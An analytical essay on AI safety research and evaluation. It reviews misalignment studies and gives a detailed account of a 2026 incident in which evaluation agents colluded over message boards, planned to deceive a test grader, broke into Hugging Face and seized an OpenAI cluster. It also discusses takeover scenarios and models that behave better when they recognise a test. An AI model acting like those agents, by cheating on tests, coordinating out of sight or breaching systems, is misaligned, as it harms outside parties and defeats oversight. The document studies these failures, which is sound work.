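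After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that those four would all score worst is about 0.8 percent. Relying on the earlier tests would have led to the wrong prediction.

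Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. In a separate experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, a connection the model had not already learned. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those views. The technique therefore had a predictable effect when it added an association but not when it had to replace one, although the model's answers beforehand looked equally convincing in both cases.

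A fix can also look successful because the tests don't resemble the training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, and some of the misbehaviour was unrelated to poison or recipes.

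They found the same pattern with training data in which the model writes insecure code without warning the user. When 90 percent of the data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent when it was asked to format its answers like computer code. Another model trained on insecure code still misbehaved in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

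Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Instructions that resembled the one used in training could trigger misalignment, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and think all three remedies may still be worth using because they reduce misbehaviour overall. But a developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the misalignment was gone.

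### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures that models already have, including deception, flattery, invented facts, power seeking and reward hacking. They assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce these failures in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared what they learned.

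The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. If a method covers 0.8 of the distance on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. An agent therefore could not get a high score by doing well on some benchmarks and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

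The best methods covered between 26 percent of the distance, for flattery, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark that the agents had not used. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor questions a model over several turns. The methods still worked when the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents had developed with only one benchmark did not carry over to other tests, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

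The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

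In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. A developer might want to use a current model to align its successor in this way. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of Petri audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results.

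These are good results for known failures, but they are much weaker evidence about unknown ones, because every test measured a fault the agents set out to fix. An unseen benchmark for deception can show whether a method works on new examples of deception, but it can't reveal a different fault that nobody has named. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. It also says the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the condition under which Jose and Stastny's remedy failed.

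Fixing one fault may also not help with others. Chen and colleagues note that reducing one alignment failure can make another worse, so when they worked on all ten together, they rejected methods that did this. They could do so only because they could measure all ten. A more informative experiment would be to work on nine failures and then measure the tenth. If the tenth improved too, the method would probably be doing more than fixing the failures it targeted, although the tenth would still be a failure that somebody already knew how to measure.

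### Four ways a safe result can mislead

In the Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares AI safety research with car safety research. A car company can crash a test car to get a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers can try a new model on quiet roads first, and the company can recall the cars if a problem still gets through. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result may be weaker evidence of safety for an advanced AI system than for a car.

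The Lance Armstrong problem is that a system that seems to behave better may only have become better at hiding its bad behaviour. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but investigators later found that he had run a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change a deceptive model's training and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned when it would be caught. Dubiński and colleagues' models had a cruder version of the problem, since they could behave well on the standard questions without any plan to deceive.

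The King Lear problem is that a system may behave well while people are in control and differently once they are not. Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly limited their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators could test those cars on real roads, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to take over, as Yudkowsky also argues. Karnofsky suggests training a model on simulated chances to take over, but a sufficiently capable model might recognise the simulation.

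The lab mice problem is that researchers have to study systems that lack the abilities they are worried about. When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, and he wasn't certain that researchers could teach one to. He called for better model organisms and expected the problem to be temporary. It has already eased, as the reward-hacking studies show. He worried that by the time suitable systems existed, developers might be moving too fast to learn much from them. Bostrom proposed a pause at that point for the same reason.

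The first contact problem concerns systems far more capable than people. They might coordinate so well that people could not use one to help supervise another, or reason with concepts that people could not understand. Karnofsky compares preparing for this to preparing to meet extraterrestrials. Weak-to-strong experiments address part of the problem, because a weaker model supervises a stronger one. But the researchers know the correct answers and understand the tasks, so they can see when the supervision has failed.

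These four problems call for different evidence. Better model organisms help with the lab mice problem, but more tests of the same kind won't settle whether a model is behaving well only in order to pass them. For that problem, Karnofsky looks to research on models' internals, which might reveal deception that their behaviour doesn't.

### What the ape experiments got wrong

Researchers can also read too much into bad behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes this criticism of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of aims that people did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

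The best-known of those projects involved a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. In 1979 his trainer, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, reviewed videos and concluded that Nim had mostly copied his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think that ape researchers in general attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They worry that researchers studying scheming are repeating these mistakes.

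The criticism partly applies to the misalignment experiments too. In Jose and Stastny's blackmail scenario, the researchers supplied both the threat to the model and the information it could use for blackmail, and another AI model judged the first model's behavior. The model may have been continuing a story in the obvious way. Their study also shows that describing what a model believes can mislead. By the usual tests, the model believed that reward hacking was acceptable, but that description led to a wrong prediction about the effect of further training.

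Experimenters can reply that much of this work no longer depends on anecdotes. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, compared questions that differed mainly in whether they mentioned the sea, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Jose and Stastny ran each condition four or five times and included models that could not cheat. These controls show that the training changed the models' behaviour, however their intentions are best described. Experimenters could also say that intentions may matter little to the victim, since Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines regardless of why OpenAI's agents attacked them.

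A model's intentions matter more for predicting later models than how often it misbehaves. If a model blackmails someone because the scenario reads like a thriller, a later model that is better at separating fiction from reality may stop. If it does so to avoid being monitored, a later model may do it more effectively. The same rate of blackmail in today's model would support both forecasts so, as Summerfield and colleagues say, researchers need a theory of the cause before they can extrapolate.

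### Predicting the next model

The most direct way to test whether such experiments carry over is to make a prediction before the next model exists. Researchers with access to the current model would write down how often they expect its successor to show some fault, or how much they expect a remedy to reduce it. Once the successor was trained, they would check whether their forecast was closer to the result than a simple guess that nothing would change. Suppose the current model deceives users in 30 percent of tests, the researchers predict 12 percent for the next one, and the true figure is 15 percent. Their forecast is off by 3 points and the simple guess by 15, so they have learned something useful from their experiments. One success might be luck, so they would need to repeat this for many faults and several generations of models, and publish the failures as well.

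Burns and colleagues partly tested whether methods developed on today's models work on later ones. They held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods. Their results on GPT-4 therefore show that some methods work on a larger model than the ones used to develop them. But GPT-4 already existed, and it had the same general design and training data as the smaller models.

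Their results also show why extrapolation is difficult. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks, but on chess puzzles, larger students of the same supervisor recovered less. A researcher who extrapolated from the language tasks to chess would have got the direction of the trend wrong.

The larger models in Chen and colleagues' study also already existed, and the researchers trained each one with the selected method before measuring it. Their experiment shows that a method can be repeated on a somewhat larger model, but not that anyone could have predicted how well the method would work or which new faults the larger model would have.

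For unknown failures, Chen and colleagues propose training an AI forecaster. It would receive information about how developers trained one generation of models and what went wrong, then predict new or rare failures in the next. Researchers could test it on past generations instead of waiting for new ones. They would have to make sure that the forecaster's training data did not describe the failures it was supposed to predict, which would be hard with a language model trained on recent text. Chen and colleagues leave this for future work.

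A record of successful forecasts would not solve the King Lear problem, because researchers could check only behaviour that they can safely observe. But it would help them estimate the share of early safety knowledge that remains useful later, which was the most important number in Gan's model. If a remedy removes 60 percent of a fault in the current model and 48 percent in the next, it has kept 80 percent of its effect. If it kept 80 percent with each new generation, about half of the original effect would remain after three generations (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

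## Whether AI gives survivable failures to learn from

The argument for early research would be weaker if AI systems had real accidents that people could survive and investigate. Wentworth conjectured that a catastrophic error could arrive with no warning signs, leaving researchers without anything like aviation's crashes and near misses to learn from. They would be much better off with survivable failures that are serious enough to learn from but limited enough to correct, such as the one OpenAI had in July 2026.

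### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI runs tests like this to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. On 7 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

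Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone reach the flag. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found traces of one another on shared internal software, and began leaving messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, reconstructed what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

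The break-in began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI staff to discover what the agents had done, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

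### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that Fortune (2026) was mostly wrong when it reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, because the agents already had them.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. So instead of submitting their flags, they started several large projects to deceive or tamper with the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any of these agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

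OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating, but the accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find.

The agents' written reasoning contains little sign of hostility towards Hugging Face. Many noted that the attack was unethical or outside their task but joined anyway because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the grader. A few refused, including one that wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

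The investigation behind these findings had unusual access but tight limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took over its research cluster. It could also remove non-public information from the published text, and the investigators' remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* contrasted these terms with the access and editorial independence of NTSB air accident investigators.

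Anthropic had a problem similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. One explanation was that the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, which Shapira (2026) called an "excuse" in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. If this explanation is correct, better-configured tests would prevent some of these breaches, but a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real could still cause harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

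### What researchers expected in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, records what some researchers thought in 2016 would go wrong. It described five kinds of accident, mostly using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot, when no AI system could yet do such a job.

| Expected failure | Example from 2016 | What had happened by late 2026 |
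|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it | Agents trying to pass a test broke into another company's servers |
| Reward hacking | The robot switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | Widespread, both in laboratory studies and at Hugging Face |
| Too little supervision | The robot cannot ask its owner about every object before throwing it away | Investigators had to rely on a model to read most of the transcripts |
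| Unsafe exploration | The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Agents experimenting during training reached the internet in May |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Habits learned in an office prove dangerous in a factory | OpenAI thinks training in permitted teamwork led to forbidden teamwork |

The first two rows are clear successes. The other three are partial because the events only loosely resemble the predictions. The 2016 paper also described a hypothetical system that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly classifies a region as short of electricity. The reports on the 2026 incidents describe nothing comparable, and the physical accidents on the list have generally been much slower to appear than the digital ones.

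The paper mostly considered one machine and its owner. It did not anticipate hundreds of agents dividing up work, recruiting one another and passing projects on to successors when their time ran out. OpenAI found that agents sometimes adopted one another's goals. One agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another posted a message telling it to.

It also did not anticipate models that reason in readable text before they act, which has proved very useful for safety. Investigators could see from this text why agents joined the attack, and they found that agents inclined to falsify records of their actions showed no inclination to falsify their reasoning. OpenAI says the monitors it now uses to read this text would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and the monitors were not running on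 the test.

A list of broad categories with no dates or probabilities is easy to match with later events. The paper's defences are a somewhat stricter test of foresight, because they show whether its authors understood the problem well enough to prepare for it. The paper suggested isolating a system from the process that scores it, but warned that isolation would not catch every fault. It also suggested planting weaknesses and watching whether the system exploited them. Ten years later, both ideas still make sense for agents like those on ExploitGym.

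Opinions differ on how well people foresaw the details. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), called the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. But Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, listed five things she had got badly wrong when she began investigating it: the number of agents, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to alter records. The general prediction that capable systems would cheat held up well, but the form the cheating took surprised even Cotra, who had followed the subject closely and already knew the outline of the case.

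### A takeover in outline

Christiano discussed the episode in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents escaped from isolation, found allies, gained access to more and more computers, worked on ways to hide what they were doing, and ended up in control of the cluster running their own evaluation. The two main differences Wiblin lists are that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

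Wiblin also writes that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes to work. Christiano was milder in the first lecture, where he called the fixes "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop.

The argument depends on whether more capable agents would acquire the two missing elements. Christiano thinks a system trained to seek high scores would have a reason to interfere with anyone able to lower them. The agents at OpenAI already treated the grader as something to defeat. If they had believed that people were reading their records, the same reasoning might have led them to treat those people the same way. That is an extrapolation, since in the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to alter records wrote only about fooling the automated grader.

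Cotra went further than Christiano in one respect, guessing that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company for a long time. They might then weaken the company's monitoring, bring newer models into their group and gradually gain control of the company's research. As the company and the government came to depend on AI, the group could eventually take power.

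It is hard to know what "more than half" measures. The later steps in Cotra's account could easily be harder than the earlier ones, because people would be trying to prevent those steps. The agents at OpenAI also gave little sign of protecting themselves. On 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons investigators could not establish, and the attack slowed. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access the next day, some reported the problem to the others or decided to wait until the service recovered.

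Christiano's estimates have also varied with the question. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. His November estimate of about 50 percent was conditional on developers building as fast as they can.

### Crash tests without seatbelts

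The writer Richard Hanania is more optimistic. In *What if We're Already “Solving” Alignment?* (2026), he argues that most of the worrying AI incidents happened in tests where developers had first removed the usual protections. He compares this to crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would destroy many dummies but would not show that cars are inherently unsafe. He accepts that there are reasons for concern but considers some of the coverage too alarmist.

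OpenAI's measurements support him. The agents on ExploitGym ran without ChatGPT's standard instructions, surrounding software and automatic checks. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during this test and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring with so many agents. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure without the protections and 0.05 percent would with them, the number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to 10. A single agent started the main message board at OpenAI, and hundreds of others then joined. Ten might therefore be too many, although the protections might also reduce the number of agents who respond to an invitation.

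The comparison with car crash tests also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. A manufacturer runs a crash test on a closed track and knows the car will stay there. OpenAI's agents left their test and damaged the property of a company that had nothing to do with it. Some of the missing protections should have kept the test contained, so the incident is evidence about how developers run dangerous tests as well as how their products would behave.

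Mowshowitz had already made another objection in July, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. He argued that safeguards will not be enough if training keeps producing models that try to get around them, and that nobody knows how to fix the training. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 percent. On this view, a seatbelt is a poor comparison because it protects passengers without making crashes less frequent.

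Hanania also argues that the risks of new technologies, apart from medical and health discoveries, usually show themselves quickly, as they did with the first cars, railways and aircraft. If the same is true of AI, developers will see most of its dangers while they are small. Wentworth's case of leaded petrol is a counterexample, and Cotra gives a reason why AI might become another. The agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have been, and she is unsure whether another warning this clear will come before it is too late.

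Christiano told reporters before his lectures that the recent incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. But he thought that much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, might do irreversible harm in similar ways. Even if he and Hanania agreed about everything that happened in July, they could still disagree about that risk.

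### Whether the small failure and the large one share a cause

In aviation, a survivable failure can be nearly identical to a later fatal one. The DC-10 cargo door that blew off over Ontario in 1972 had the same faulty latch design as the one that caused the Paris crash two years later. Properly fixing the latch after the first accident would have prevented the second.

OpenAI names four causes of the July attack: reward hacking, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals. One of the training runs that contributed to the research model rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. The seemingly impossible tasks appear to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed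 on the message board.

All four causes could contribute to a catastrophe in which very capable agents pursued high scores by any means. Studying the July attack would then be useful in the same way as studying the latch. The attack would reveal much less about how to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model that had hidden its long-term aims through every test, like Yudkowsky's dishonest borrower, because the agents in the July attack had short-term aims and legible reasoning.

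Some lessons apply whatever the agents wanted. Isolating a test properly, reading what agents write and making sure that somebody can stop a run would all make an attack harder. But these measures are also the ones that work least well against a system capable enough to defeat them. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) identifies three properties that together would make a superintelligent model especially dangerous: it could do enormous harm quickly, it could differ greatly from earlier models, and nobody could easily alter it once it was in wide use. The research model behind the July attack lacked at least the last of these. It had never left OpenAI, so the company was able to lock its files away.

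### Repairing the cause or only its visible form

The events before the break-in show how easily a repair can miss the cause. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal software they were using. Security staff treated the crash as an ordinary security problem. They closed one known hole and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

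OpenAI then restarted its evaluations. The first agents in the investigators' records began running at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were communicating again by a different route. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pieces together both reports and counts three groups of agents over three months. The second and third each formed after OpenAI had wiped out the one before. Patel calls the groups civilisations, which overstates how organised they were. OpenAI had removed the messages and one way of sending them, but had not changed whatever made the models look for one another.

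Since the attack, OpenAI has been training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This training targets the causes as OpenAI understands them, but outside investigators have not confirmed that understanding because their assignment did not include the behaviour's origins in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent inquiries to examine those origins and whether a developer's planned remedies address the root causes.

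Researchers could check a remedy by testing it where the cause is present but the familiar symptoms are not. For example, they could give the retrained model impossible tasks in accounting or law, with no hacking involved, and measure how often it forges a result. Suppose the model cheated on 20 percent of impossible tasks of every kind before retraining, and cheats on only 1 percent of those in ExploitGym afterwards. If its rate in accounting has fallen to 2 percent, the training has probably reduced cheating in general. If that rate is still 17 percent, the model has mostly learned how to behave on ExploitGym.

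Repairing only visible failures is dangerous because it leaves the ones that are harder to see. In a story Christiano published in April 2021, people correct each failure they notice, and the systems that remain are increasingly good at producing reassuring reports. Redwood Research staff recalled the story on their podcast about the attack, *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident*. A survivable failure can make matters worse in this way if the developer learns to stop one behaviour and the next model learns to avoid being seen doing it.

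### The time between failures

The DC-10's manufacturer and the FAA had 21 months between the two cargo door failures, which was long enough to replace a latch, but they did not do it properly. OpenAI had about six weeks between the late-May observation and the attack, and only days between the crash of its internal software and the restart of its tests.

Understanding the attack took longer. METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the outside investigation on 29 July and published the results on 26 August, but the investigation left much out of scope. METR thinks a full inquiry into such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. If an inquiry takes three months and designing and testing a remedy takes another three, the remedy will be ready at about the time Cotra expects agents to be able to hide inside a company.

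Christiano believes the time available is shrinking. In his second lecture he cited a benchmark of jobs that take freelance workers about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2 percent to around 40 percent in a year, Infobae reports. He also said that over the previous two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI research from 50 percent to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the new figure. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years.

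In an interview at about the same time, Christiano said that developers' methods of assessing risk would probably not detect a loss of control until it was too late. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the danger Christiano describes is very close to what he might have described in 2016, except that it is arriving sooner. But in *AI #194* Mowshowitz writes that people have revised their forecasts too much in response to recent evidence, and that they should be prepared for 2029 to look mostly normal.

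If he is right about that, there may be several more incidents like the one in July, with enough time after each to find its causes and test a remedy on the next generation of models. On the faster schedule, developers might have time for only one full inquiry. The obvious choice would be the July attack, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot".

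## What keeps researchers working on failures that have not happened

After the July attack, OpenAI's staff had transcripts to read, causes to look for and a remedy to test. Most anticipatory safety researchers have no such event to work from. If they succeed, the failure never happens, so nobody can identify the people they saved.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, complains in the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan* that "few reward acts of prevention". He imagines a legislator who requires every airliner to have a locked, bulletproof cockpit door from 10 September 2001. The law prevents the next day's attacks. But the airlines resent the cost, pilots find the doors a nuisance, and voters may remove the legislator for wasting money. He dies thinking he did nothing useful. Taleb believes that recognition pleases even people who say they don't want it.

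US regulators required stronger cockpit doors only after the September 11 attacks. The doors later contributed to a disaster in March 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew into a mountainside, killing all 150 people aboard. Nobody can count the hijackings that the doors have prevented.

Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose people give a danger a 50 percent chance of being real, and a real danger would certainly cause a disaster without a safeguard. If the safeguard always works, years without a disaster leave the probability at 50 percent, because there would have been no disaster either way. If the safeguard has only an 80 percent chance of preventing a disaster over the whole period, the probability afterward is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1), or about 44 percent, so the researchers' success makes their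 subject look slightly less important.

Like safety research, vaccines prevent harm that nobody sees, but a trial can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. Researchers can make similar comparisons for the lesser faults of existing AI models. OpenAI, for example, measured how often a model attacked infrastructure with and without its usual protections. Researchers can't make such a comparison for a catastrophe that would happen only once. Those who want evidence that their work matters therefore have a reason to prefer working on faults that models already show.

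### Searching under the streetlight

John Wentworth argued in 2022 that research should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails. He thinks most of the field works on easier problems instead. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He attributes the drift mainly to selection. In his example, two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field at the same time. Alice studies how to get a model to report the information it has, even if it could tamper with the sensors people use to check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob studies debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. He produces some small but tangible results,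 so he continues and funders keep paying him.

This process can change a field even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 50 people start on problems like Alice's and 50 on problems like Bob's. If 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second leave each year, 8 people from the first group and about 40 from the second remain after two years. About five-sixths of the field then works on problems like Bob's, which give quick results.

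Wentworth adds a second explanation, which he calls flinching away. In his example, a researcher called Carol notices that sensor tampering could make failures undetectable and wonders how to manage without reliable sensors. She sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the easier work is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Often she doesn't think about it again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

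As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He says such people tend to see how to start on the hard problems. He would also have them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

Wentworth acknowledges that his account of selection would apply whether or not the measurable problems were the right ones. He assumes that they are mostly the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. One later reviewer of the essay disputed his description of the people entering the field and argued that much of what he criticises is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems on which they can make progress. Another reviewer found the idea of flinching away insightful, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem.

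A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shows how a ranking can favour work that produces results soon. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores, each out of 5. An area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability therefore gets 10 and ranks below an area with 4 for both, which gets 16.

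Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Eight areas rated highly for importance but not for tractability on this scale, including Alice's problem of getting models to report what they know. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting several years. A funder who used only the combined score would usually pass them over. But only a few people rated each area, with just three or four rating the top one, so the exact order means little.

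### Google DeepMind changes its approach to interpretability

About a year after Wentworth's essay, a team at Google DeepMind argued for moving closer to measurable problems. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the calculations inside it. It had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed with progress towards this goal, both their own and other people's. They now wanted to check their work on "proxy tasks", measurable exercises on existing models that stand in for a problem expected with later ones.

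Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic took a pair of contrasting prompts and found the difference between the internal activity they produced. This difference, a list of numbers called a steering vector, roughly represented the model's awareness of being tested. They then subtracted it while the model was working:

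new activity = old activity − strength × steering vector

With the subtraction, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The researchers had partly repaired a test that no longer worked, without understanding most of what was happening inside the model. They still had to check whether the subtraction itself had caused some of the misbehaviour, a check that Nanda and colleagues regard as a central difficulty of such work.

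Nanda's team had learned the value of such tasks from its research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to an idea people can understand. The team measured how closely the approximation matched the original for a given number of items. The match improved, but nobody knew how close it had to be for the method to be useful.

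The team learned more by testing a prediction. If the dictionary items captured real ideas, a detector built from them should work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary detector. It mostly did not work better. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided they did not justify so much of the field's effort.

This case complicates the dispute with Wentworth, because the closeness of the match was itself a streetlight. Researchers could improve it every month without knowing whether they were getting closer to anything that mattered. Nanda and colleagues recommend asking in advance whether success on a task would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the larger goal. They also warn that a good score can mislead. A lie detector that recognises only a model's explicit plans to lie could pass every test and still miss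 a model that lies more carefully.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that when a problem has no good proxy task, researchers should usually wait until more capable models make it easier to study. Wentworth would probably object most to this advice, because he thinks these are often the problems that most need attention now. The team can reply that it has seen researchers lose months to ideas that led nowhere. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and prefers research that should be useful within about ten years.

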